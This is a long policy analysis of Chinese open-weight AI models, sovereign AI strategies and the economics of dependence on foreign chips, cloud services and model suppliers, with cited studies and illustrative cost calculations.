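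WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, but in August it was still settling its leadership. Any state may join WAICO, whose priorities are training and joint research, support for the United Nations' work on AI, and a service that matches countries' needs with suppliers. The matching service could introduce the health ministry to a Chinese company, much as American diplomats would present a consortium's package. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt standards led by China.

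Chinese officials base their case on fairness. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of China's open models (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), explains that Beijing contrasts its openness with American export controls and closed models, which it portrays as barriers to sharing the benefits of AI. Chinese developers also release open models because their researchers gain standing abroad by publishing good ones, and because the companies hope that people who start with a free model will later pay for other services.

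Many countries may be receptive to this message. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that the technology "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Johanna Costigan writes that she thinks China's offers probably carry more weight in countries without a leading AI lab, which is most countries. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the same collection, calls WAICO a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack. She finds the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to create such bodies, but wanted to see a broader range of members before believing it had real traction.

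### The American warning

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes two cycles through which open models could strengthen China. It is a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

The first cycle is in software. Chinese labs publish their weights and charge little for hosted access, so developers adopt their models. Some developers adapt a model to a narrower task and publish the result, known as a derivative. Other labs build on this work, the next models improve, and more developers adopt them. By the end of 2025, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Its most downloaded model late that year was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had built from one of Alibaba's. A popular free model also helps a new company attract engineers, investors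 and customers.

Industry drives the second cycle. Cheap models let manufacturers, logistics companies and robot makers use AI, and their operations produce data that can't be collected from the internet. The data improves the models, which makes further uses worthwhile. At one factory in Guangdong, AI using data from high-definition cameras improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

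Small models connect the two cycles. Adapting a small open model to inspect parts in a factory takes far less computing power than training a leading model in a lab. Luong therefore argues that American controls on advanced chips slow the largest training runs but do little to slow industrial use. She also expects that if developers everywhere start from Chinese models, China will influence the design, data formats and security of their AI systems.

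The prediction that Chinese models will win most countries depends only on the first step of this argument, that low prices and open weights lead to adoption. The later steps, from adoption to a stronger China, are less certain. Derivatives of Chinese models on Hugging Face are public, so American developers can learn from them too. DeepSeek, in turn, built some of its smaller models on Meta's open-weight Llama, and according to Luong, Meta began to retreat from open releases partly because Chinese labs were gaining so much from them.

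The industrial cycle depends mainly on factories in China. If a Kenyan clinic runs Qwen on its own server, Alibaba receives no data from it. Even inside China, companies have trouble pooling the data they collect. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

In January 2026 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned that Chinese government subsidies were helping the country's AI companies undercut American ones. Microsoft sells cloud services and access to AI models, so it stands to gain if governments treat cheap Chinese competition as unfair.

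*China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, a Google-sponsored brief by Lee for the Hudson Institute, argues that Chinese companies offer the region's developing countries AI that is "good enough", cheap and available immediately, often bundled with data centres, energy projects, training and loans. In Lee's view, these companies will accept lower profits to establish themselves first, as China did in solar panels and electric vehicles. The commercial interests behind these warnings are a good reason to examine prices and costs before accepting the claim about subsidies, though they don't make the warnings false.

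### Why users want the weights as well as a low price

For a small user, the saving from a cheap Chinese API is quite modest. Luong compares two models that had the same score on a composite of performance tests in January 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from China, cost $1.20 per million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. At the ministry's 20 million tokens a day:

> Kimi K2.5: 20 × $1.20 = $24 a day, or about $8,800 a year
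> GPT-5.2: 20 × $4.81 = $96 a day, or about $35,100 a year

The ministry would save about $26,000 a year. A software company that used a hundred times as many tokens would save $2.6 million, so price matters much more to heavy users. An American company could remove this advantage by cutting its prices, but would find it harder to match what users gain from having the weights.

With the weights on its own server, the ministry keeps patients' questions to itself and doesn't depend on an account that a supplier could close. If Moonshot went bankrupt or the Chinese government ordered it to stop serving foreigners, the ministry's copy would keep working. The licence determines what the ministry may do with that copy, and Chinese developers have made their licences more generous. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that Alibaba restricted some of its 2024 Qwen models to research but released Qwen3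 in 2025 under a standard licence that allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it.

Open weights also help with languages that few paying customers use, because training an existing model further on local text takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. Qwen3 supports 119 languages, and its versions range from about 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, so a local team can choose one that fits its machines. AI Singapore, a government-backed program, has adapted models from Alibaba, Google and Meta to Southeast Asian languages and cultures, and Singapore chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model. Some developers of closed models also sell customisation, but the customised model usually stays on their servers.

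To host a model locally, however, the ministry would need a server and people to maintain it, which at its volume could easily cost more than $8,800 a year. Local hosting therefore makes most sense for users who value privacy and control or who have heavy workloads. Foong Chee Mun, who runs the Malaysian developer YTL AI Labs, told The Wire China, a business magazine, that open source "is something that you can control". Malaysian developers also look to China for large models. A machine-learning specialist at a Malaysian consultancy said his firm wanted the biggest model available and that Western companies had no comparable open offering.

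These advantages matter much less to the general public. An Indonesian researcher told The Wire China that his country's developers "will always pick the cheapest one". But another researcher, who had worked with students at ten Indonesian universities, found none using Qwen or DeepSeek daily. They mostly used ChatGPT. Luong also concedes that American companies still lead in most applications, including chatbots and coding assistants. So the prediction is more convincing for developers choosing a model to build on than for people choosing a chatbot.

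### Whether adoption gives China revenue or control

Developers earn no money when someone downloads an open model. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Chinese developers, like Western developers of open models, still rely on indirect income. They use the free model to attract many users, then try to sell those users other products. It is too early to tell how well this works.

Alteredverse, a Singapore start-up that makes virtual worlds, runs Alibaba's Qwen model on its own servers while it tests products and may move to Alibaba's cloud when they launch. Alibaba would then earn money from renting out servers but still nothing from the model. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business of their own, so they depend more on partners. Huawei, for example, markets DeepSeek's models through its cloud in South Africa.

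Cloud customers may not want AI. An Indonesian partner of Huawei told The Wire China that it had signed up 60 to 80 clients for Huawei's cloud, but only ten had shown interest in AI models. A representative of a large Chinese technology company was gloomier, comparing his employer's efforts in Indonesia to "dropping an ice cube in a hotpot". If Lee is right that Chinese companies will put market presence before profit, weak sales won't stop them for some time. How long they can afford this depends on their costs and any state support.

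The maker of a downloaded model also has little control over the people who use it. Alibaba can't read the ministry's questions, raise the price of a copy it has given away or switch that copy off. This is a serious problem for the American warning, because suppliers usually get their leverage from being able to do those things. It also supports China's description of open models as a public good.

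The American reply is that influence can grow through habit, as developers learn one family of models, build tools around it and come back for the next version. In DigiChina, Schaefer describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to create dependence on the whole Chinese stack, especially while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking. This could well happen, but users would have to take further steps, such as moving to a Chinese cloud or buying Huawei's chips. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly argue that a user who runs an open model on a foreign company's cloud still depends on that company. A user who keeps the model on local machines, however, can decline the next version.

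### Whether the best Chinese models will stay open

Some Chinese companies have begun to restrict their models. The Wire China reports that Alibaba's latest Qwen models are closed and require a subscription. MiniMax still publishes its models' weights, but its new licence entitles it to a share of the money made from especially profitable uses. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek continue to release their models openly.

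Schaefer gives two reasons why more labs might follow Alibaba. Training a leading model keeps getting more expensive, so labs need more revenue, and more capable models are more dangerous to release to everyone. The first reason follows from the doubts about income, because labs will be tempted to stop giving models away if the free ones don't bring in enough paying customers.

Government policy could also change. Xi reaffirmed his support for open source in Shanghai, but also called for stronger laws and controls on AI. Another contributor to DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, pointed to media reports that Beijing might limit access to Chinese open models. In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on some AI technologies. Meinhardt and colleagues recall the government's crackdown on technology platforms that began in late 2020. They suggest that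 a major accident or security threat involving AI could lead the government to restrict open models just as quickly.

Existing copies would survive such a change but gradually fall behind. The health ministry might not mind for several years, because questions about clinic opening hours don't get harder, but a company that sells programming tools would suffer within months. More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful open models, so the harm would be limited if only one or two made the change, though an order from Beijing could affect them all.

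Users could then turn to open models from other countries. OpenAI released two in August 2025 and Nvidia another in March 2026, and Mistral in France also publishes strong ones. At the end of 2025, users had few good options outside China. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 22 Chinese releases outranked the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers. But if users care more about having open weights than about having a Chinese model, a good American or French model could draw many of them away. To win most countries, Chinese labs would then have to keep publishing models close to their best.

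### Censorship and security

The risks of using a Chinese model depend partly on where it runs. If the ministry used a Chinese company's app or API, patients' questions would go to a company subject to Chinese law. Hosting the model locally avoids that but doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Luong warns that Chinese models may censor topics to comply with political pressure and China's rules.

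Such problems may persist in a local product such as NurAI, a Malaysian model for Muslim users that its promoters describe as a collaboration with DeepSeek. The Wire China reports that, when asked about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, NurAI gave answers that matched the Chinese government's justifications. This was one journalist's experience rather than a controlled test, and it doesn't show whether the answers came from DeepSeek's training or from decisions in Malaysia. A ministry could check by putting the same questions to the original model and the adapted one, in each language it plans to use.

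The evidence on security is somewhat firmer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found DeepSeek's open models more susceptible to cyber risks than comparable American models, according to Luong. NIST published its evaluation in September 2025, so the result doesn't cover later models and may not apply to Qwen or Kimi. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, so buyers would be wise to look for other tests to consider alongside NIST's.

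They should be just as careful with developers' own figures. Meinhardt and colleagues note that NIST's testing centre found many leading models performed differently in independent tests than their makers had reported. Open weights have an advantage here, because the ministry can test a fixed copy for as long as it likes, retrain it and add filters before the public uses it. These steps can't rule out every hidden fault, and a small ministry may lack the staff to carry them out.

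How much these problems matter depends on what the model is used for. A history tutor for schools might need to discuss Xinjiang, which a chatbot about vaccinations would rarely have to do. Weak security is a problem for both, especially if the system can open files or send messages. Buyers also differ in how much they worry. Luong suggests that some businesses choose American models for political and security reasons even when Chinese ones are nearly as good and much cheaper. In Southeast Asia, The Wire China found fewer qualms about Chinese AI, and some people there consider American AI just as bad.

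## The argument for depending on neither power

Many governments outside the United States and China want to use both countries' AI without depending on either. Any foreign supplier may raise its prices, go bankrupt or receive orders from its own government, so these governments want to spread their purchases and own what they can. Few expect to make everything at home. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) looks at India and the United Arab Emirates and concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they can still avoid depending on the United States or China.

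African officials often talk about ownership and income. South Africa's deputy communications minister, Mondli Gungubele, said in November 2026 that "adoption is not the same as ownership" and that much of the value of African users' data still leaves the continent (Tredger, 2026, *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty*). Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, has proposed three questions for judging whether a country takes part in the AI economy or merely serves as a market (Whitehead, 2026, *'A Market, Not a Participant'*). Policymakers who met in Tangier in April 2026 wanted to store, process and govern African data in Africa (allAfrica, 2026, *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence*).

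A prominent worry in Europe is that AI services could suddenly be cut off. When an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might stop working overnight, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

Southeast Asian countries have long balanced between great powers. Malaysia's former trade minister has said the country's neutrality includes access to both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, as Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) note in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*. In the Fulcrum commentary *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption*, Tobias Burgers and Tran Thao Nguyen compare such policies to the region's hedging in the Cold War, but think the policies have only partly worked, since most local products adapt American or Chinese models.

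Gulf governments have more to bargain with. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes the Emirates as deliberately aligned with Washington, using capital and energy to win access to advanced models and data-centre investment. Saudi Arabia's state-owned HUMAIN stresses its independence from both powers and invests in Arabic models, although Chatham House notes that Huawei's cloud business is active in the kingdom.

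### Four meanings of sovereignty

The term "sovereign AI" covers at least four arrangements, and the health ministry could have any one of them without the others.

| Arrangement | Main protection | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the data centre | Nobody else can give the machines to another customer | Supplies of chips, spare parts and software |
| Running the model on national soil | Data stays in the country | Foreign orders to the operator |
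| Training a national model | Better service in local languages, and control over content | Chips, and the cost of keeping up |
| Having legal control over the operator | Foreign courts can't directly order it to disclose data or stop | The operator's own foreign suppliers |

Data stored in a country can still be subject to foreign law. Chatham House explains that under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies with headquarters in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. If Amazon ran the ministry's chatbot from the country's capital, patients' questions would stay in the country, but Amazon would still have to obey American law. A local operator would avoid that problem but would probably still need American chips, so Washington could put pressure on its suppliers instead.

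"Training" can mean adapting an open-weight model to a national language or building a leading model from scratch. Adapting one costs single-digit millions of dollars, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, while building one costs hundreds of millions or more. A country that adapts a model still needs the original developer for the next big improvement. Chatham House warns that relying on open models such as DeepSeek's or Meta's Llama may still be a form of dependence.

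### The layered strategy of Woodward and Rogoyski

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer and at what cost. They write mainly about cyber security, where losing a frontier model could leave a country's defenders with weaker tools than its attackers. They recommend six measures together:

1. Negotiate access guarantees with the producing state, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.
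2. Run the models behind sensitive government services and critical infrastructure on machines under national control.
3. Keep open-weight models in reserve.
4. Pool computing capacity with other countries, as the European Union (EU) does with supercomputers.
5. Train people to evaluate, adapt and operate models, and give them reasons to stay.
6. Keep investing in basic security, such as software updates and careful management of passwords.

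A hospital following this advice might use an American model for daily work, have a second supplier in another jurisdiction, and keep an open-weight model on domestic machines. Woodward and Rogoyski want operators of critical services to practise switching to the backup, so that they would have a weaker service rather than none if their main model were withdrawn. They also want local copies of the weights, because a government can shut down a download site or a hosted service as easily as an API.

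Storing the weights is the cheap part. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. But Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators to run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip:

> 64 × $30,000 ≈ $1.9 million
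> 64 × $50,000 = $3.2 million

That would buy one installation but not spare machines, staff or electricity, and a small buyer would probably pay more per chip. They estimate that a national system for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The ministry's chatbot could use a much smaller model.

Of these measures, basic security may be the best value for a poor country. AI-assisted attacks have so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski think spending a pound on fixing these almost certainly buys more protection today than spending it on training a model.

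### Why they rule out training at the frontier

The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski use. If a government matched the leaders' spending once and then kept its budget level, three years later the leaders would be outspending it by a factor of:

> 2.4³ ≈ 14 at the slower rate
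> 3.5³ ≈ 43 at the faster rate

Electricity is an obstacle as well as money. A frontier cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about 5 for Isambard-AI, Britain's public supercomputer in Bristol, and new power connections take years. Few countries have enough researchers, and the leading labs keep much of their know-how to themselves.

Matching older models is getting easier. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost single-digit millions in 2026. A determined state can therefore build something like last year's model, but it will still be behind the leaders because they use better algorithms too.

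Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, is more hopeful about countries acting together. He thinks a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, or about $125 billion a year, according to a podcast summary by Tom Reed. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on AI infrastructure. Leicht's coalition would be heavily outspent, but a group of rich countries could find the money if they agreed on who would pay and who would control the result. They would also need American accelerators unless they developed their own.

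### Fast adoption or self-reliance

Engineers who build a national model can't spend the same hours putting existing models to use. To analyse this trade-off, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, first considers whether a state wants sovereign AI for security and economic growth, control over sensitive data and infrastructure, or influence abroad. It then examines what the state builds and what it buys at each layer of the stack. CSET calls the usual result "partial sovereignty" and argues that, for countries behind the frontier, rapid adoption can matter more than self-reliance.

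CSET finds all three motives in India. The government invests in computing capacity and datasets, and Indian developers build models for the country's languages. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide much of the cloud computing those developers use, and Nvidia and AMD supply key chips. If India had waited for competitive chips of its own, its developers would have lost years. This mix gives India more control over data and language, where foreign products may serve it badly, and lets it import what would take longest to replace.

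The framework gives no rule for how much adoption a country should give up for a given gain in control. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) firmly favor adoption. They argue that middle powers, meaning countries with substantial resources but not superpower status, can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Adoption would bring AI's benefits sooner, but a country that uses foreign models everywhere also has more to lose if they become unavailable.

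### What companies sell as sovereign

Both American and Chinese companies sell products to buyers who want independence. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford HAI brief, examines what five large American companies sell as AI sovereignty.

Nvidia offers "AI factories", ready-designed data centres built around its chips and software. By June 2026 researchers had found them in 25 countries, often with a national telephone company as the operator. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. The customer gets local data storage and a local operator, but switching to another chipmaker would mean rewriting a lot of code. Washington can also hold up deliveries, as it did when export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

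Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell sovereign clouds with different degrees of separation. At the lowest level, the American company runs the service and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, tacitly admitting that they could receive one.

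More separation is possible if a local company runs the cloud. In France, S3NS runs one on Google's technology, but S3NS is majority-owned by the French company Thales, so American authorities would find it harder to demand its data. The most isolated versions have no connection to the supplier's global network and mainly serve defence and critical infrastructure. Even these use American technology, and some analysts doubt that they are safe from a remote shutdown.

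OpenAI sells localised access to its closed models and sometimes helps arrange data centres. By the time the Stanford brief appeared, OpenAI had shelved its data-centre project in Britain, so a country can lose a "sovereign" project through an ordinary business decision. Chinese companies make similar offers. According to CSET, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) markets "sovereign" infrastructure that combines Chinese models with hardware on the customer's premises.

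Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such offers often shift dependence rather than remove it, and that governments should aim for more choice, not complete independence. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and one of the brief's four contributors is a consultant to Google. These ties make the brief's criticism of those companies' products more convincing. Its advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers suits the companies, though most of the other analysts here give the same advice.

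### The cost of duplication

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* that national AI systems may duplicate existing ones, be underused or perform worse than foreign alternatives. Satellite navigation is a precedent. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives to the American GPS, which Washington could deny to others in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski use the same example to warn AI-producing countries that even friendly states will pay for duplicates if they can't trust a supplier's assurances.

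A reserve system is a kind of insurance, so its annual cost *r* is worth paying if:

> *r* < *p* × *L* × *s*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *s* is the share of that loss the reserve would prevent. If a cut-off would cost a country $500 million and the reserve would prevent half of that loss, spending $20 million a year on the reserve would make sense only if the chance of a cut-off were above 8% a year. Many countries would put the risk lower, but they can reduce the reserve's net cost by also using the machines for everyday work. A national frontier model is much harder to justify as insurance because it would cost billions.

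### Weaker models

The reserve model may also be too weak for the job. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyber attacks in July 2026. In a benchmark of 41 software vulnerabilities, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it for about 20 on average. It got through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance, but the gap is still serious for a national cyber-defence agency.

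Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that countries work out which uses need frontier AI and which can rely on "good enough" AI. A chatbot about vaccinations, for example, doesn't need to be able to hack into computer systems. Many countries have yet to sort their uses this way.

Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington has both the incentive and the ability to restrict access. This complicates the argument for reserves, because a cut-off becomes most likely when the open-weight substitute is furthest behind. A reserve would still keep basic services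 running, but access to the best models would depend on bargaining.

### Two suppliers with one chokepoint

Spreading purchases across suppliers helps only if the suppliers don't fail together. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if three of those five percentage points come from a shared cause, such as a ban on chips that both use, the chance of losing both is slightly more than 3%.

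Different AI services often depend on the same supplier, so they can fail together. Vietnam's FPT offers a sovereign cloud that runs on Nvidia chips, according to Fulcrum. Japan's Noetra, a project to build Japanese models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia accelerators, according to Brookings. In June 2026, customers who reached Anthropic's models through different cloud companies all lost access at once, because the order applied to Anthropic.

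A country has more time to respond to losing its chip supply than to losing access to an API. An export ban stops new deliveries, but accelerators already in a national data centre keep working for years. Brookings proposes that middle powers use this time to stockpile chips jointly and support manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, but concedes that this would not close the gap in computing power. Malaysia wants both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which would do more to reduce its dependence on either supplier, if Huawei can deliver enough.

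Open-weight models are also politically vulnerable. In July 2026, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. American law might then affect both the closed model an ally normally uses and the open-weight model it keeps in reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski see this as another reason to store the weights in advance.

### Whether small states can bargain alone

Access guarantees offer little protection if the producing state loses nothing by breaking them. Stanford FSI suggests that countries could bargain with scarce minerals, cheap energy, valuable data or a large market. But such leverage may work only once, since a supplier that has been threatened will look for alternatives. It is unclear what states with nothing Washington wants could offer. Wong and colleagues think that Cambodia and Laos should worry less about hedging than about attracting and keeping skilled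 people.

The usual proposal is that small states should bargain together. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, recommend coordinated specialisation, and Burgers and Tran want Southeast Asia to consider an "Airbus for ASEAN AI". Airbus is a demanding model, according to Brookings, because it had capital, responsibility for delivery and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, Europe's attempt at a shared cloud and data system, had little capital and no one party responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American clouds.

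Public purchasing may offer a way round the shortage of capital. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, while the EU's current tender for large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings therefore suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit part of their public purchasing to one another's companies. Their systems might cost more than Chinese ones, so Brookings would start with areas such as power grids and hospitals, where control over the operator matters more than price.

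Washington and Beijing might both try to prevent this. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, and Daily Sabah's *Countries caught between US, China-led AI blocs* (2026) says many governments are caught between it and the China-led WAICO. Brookings cites a draft American letter saying that Pax Silica members can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It isn't clear whether Washington sent the letter, but its wording could cover even a coalition with no ties to China. A Chinese academic quoted in Wang's *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI* (2026) wants Beijing to make its products "indispensable" to middle powers.

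## How dependence forms at each layer

Beijing or Washington can make a product indispensable only if it is slow or expensive to replace, and that varies greatly across the layers of the AI stack. A programmer can move a simple chatbot to another company's model in an afternoon, but a government that has filled a data centre with one maker's chips will probably keep them for about five years.

### When switching pays

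A buyer gains from changing supplier if:

> yearly saving × years of use > one-off switching cost

The saving from switching is the price difference for work of the same quality. The cost of switching includes engineers' time, new tests, staff training, penalties under the old contract, and any months when the buyer pays both suppliers.

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on a closed model, and a rival offers an equally good one for a fifth of the price. Switching would cost $500,000.

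> yearly saving = $10 million − $2 million = $8 million
> payback time = $500,000 ÷ $8 million × 365 ≈ 23 days

The first supplier could keep this customer by cutting its price, without fully matching the rival's. If the customer looks one year ahead, it will stay as long as it pays no more than $2.5 million, which is the rival's $2 million plus the cost of moving. The switching cost therefore lets the supplier charge up to 25% more than the rival, far less than the fivefold difference it started with.

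A small buyer can find it harder than a large one to justify switching models, even if its system is simpler, because some of the migration work is the same however many tokens the buyer uses. The health ministry, for example, would save about $26,000 a year by moving its chatbot from GPT-5.2 to Kimi K2.5. At that rate, it would need 19 years to recover a migration cost of $500,000, but less than five months to recover $10,000.

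For hardware, the main cost of leaving early is the remaining life of the machines. Again as an illustration, a government buys a $500 million cluster that should last five years, then abandons it after two for another maker's chips:

> $500 million × 3/5 = $300 million

The government loses $300 million, minus the resale value of the old machines. Although that money is already spent, the loss still matters to the decision because the cluster could have done three more years of work, which the government now has to pay for again. To win the government over, a rival would have to save it more in running costs than a new cluster costs to buy, and very few could. After five years the government needs new machines anyway, so most of this barrier disappears.

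### Expensive to leave or dangerous to lose

High switching costs let a supplier raise its prices. A government that wants political concessions is more likely to threaten to stop supply altogether, and the force of that threat depends on a different calculation:

> harm from a cut-off ≈ loss per day without supply × days needed to replace it

Suppose the company with the $10 million bill loses $200,000 for each day without a model, and a hurried migration takes 30 days. A cut-off would cost it $6 million, twelve times as much as a planned move. With a tested backup that could take over within a day, the loss would fall to $200,000. So a customer that is free to leave at any time can still be coerced if it hasn't prepared to leave quickly.

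Leaving early, by contrast, would cost the government with the cluster $300 million. But if the chipmaker stopped all deliveries tomorrow, the machines would keep running, and the government would have months or years to find another supplier.

How specialised the product is matters too. Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters that hit a supplier hurt its customers most when the input was specific and hard to substitute.

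### Chips

Nvidia's customers program its accelerators through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia built for its own chips. It includes libraries of fast routines for the arithmetic that AI models need, and programmers have been adding to them for nearly two decades. Most AI developers don't use CUDA directly but write in a framework such as PyTorch, which can also run on chips from AMD, Google and Huawei. A ministry that only runs a popular model can change chips with modest effort if someone has already adapted the model to the new ones. A laboratory that wrote its own CUDA routines to speed up training has to rewrite them, check the results and recover the lost speed. CUDA therefore makes countries that train models more dependent on Nvidia than countries that only run them.

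Owners also need spare parts. An export ban could stop replacement accelerators along with new orders, and the maker could withhold software updates and repairs, but none of this would shut down a cluster at once. If 5% of its accelerators failed each year and the owner could get no replacements, about 86% would still work after three years (0.95³). The 5% rate is illustrative, and accelerators in a badly cooled data centre could fail much faster.

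Companies write off accelerators over five to six years, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). A country that replaces a fifth of its accelerators every year would have 80% of its capacity one year into an embargo and 60% after two, while its competitors kept growing. A supplier's leverage over such a country builds slowly, but is much greater over a country that has just built a data center and its power lines and is still waiting for its first delivery.

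Buyers can switch suppliers each time they replace their accelerators, but only if another supplier can provide enough of them. A country that wants tens of thousands of accelerators from a company outside the United States can turn to Huawei, whose output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found American-designed accelerators in every AI project whose chips they could identify. With so little alternative supply, even a country whose programmers could do without CUDA would struggle to stop using American chips.

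### Cloud services

Less than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year, according to the best evidence available, the *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Large customers often use more than one cloud, but still spend most of their money with one main provider.

The CMA's *Appendix H* explains how the authority counted customers who switched providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied lists of customers who spent more than $1,000 a year. The CMA identified customers whose spending with one company fell by at least 85% from one year to the next, then looked for their names on the other companies' lists. It counted a customer as a switcher if at least 60% of the lost spending had moved to a rival. For 2022 it found 41 switchers among 47,031 customers. They moved $9.1 million of revenue, or 0.13% of the total, the highest share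 in the three years it studied.

The CMA warns that these figures are rough and probably too low. Its method missed customers who moved gradually over several years, as large organisations often do, and those who went to smaller providers. Some customers stay because they are satisfied, and many told the CMA they value the quality and innovation they get. Still, Amazon and Microsoft have earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which would be hard to sustain if dissatisfied customers could leave easily.

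#### Why customers stay

Cloud companies have long charged customers egress fees for taking data out. To test whether these fees could explain the low rate of switching, the CMA's *Appendix M* multiplied the data each British customer stored by the list price for moving it. On average, moving everything once would cost no more than 10% of a year's cloud spending. A customer who switched to a rival charging 4% less would recover that cost within a typical three-year contract. The fees are a heavier burden for the smallest customers and those with a lot of data, but other obstacles must keep most customers from switching.

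Many of those costs are technical. An application built around one company's database, login system and monitoring tools often has to be partly rebuilt to run elsewhere, because rival services work differently. Staff who have spent years learning one cloud have to learn another. During a gradual move, data also has to travel between the two clouds, which slows applications down.

Contracts contribute less to dependence than one might expect. Many customers promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount, which can influence where they place new work. The CMA did not consider these deals harmful, because it found that competitors could profitably match them. It was more critical of Microsoft, which sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for its software than it charges its own cloud customers. A ministry that depends on Windows servers may therefore find Microsoft's cloud cheapest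 because of software pricing alone.

This evidence mostly concerns ordinary computing. In 2025 the CMA found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud provider, though it expected that role to grow. The ministry can leave Amazon fairly easily if it only sends questions to a model hosted there, but leaving becomes much harder once it also keeps patient records, appointment systems and staff accounts there.

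Most switching in the CMA's data was also between American companies. A country that wants to be less exposed to the US government has to move to a local, European or Chinese provider, and the CMA notes that companies outside the top three offer a narrower range of services. The ministry would therefore have to build some of the services it now rents.

#### What regulation can change

In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) chose to rely on voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), British customers who decide to move even one service will pay no egress fees, the charges for transferring data out of a cloud, for at least 180 days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that by October both companies had dropped the fees and linked their data centres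 directly to those of rivals, starting with Google. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to build systems that can move between them.

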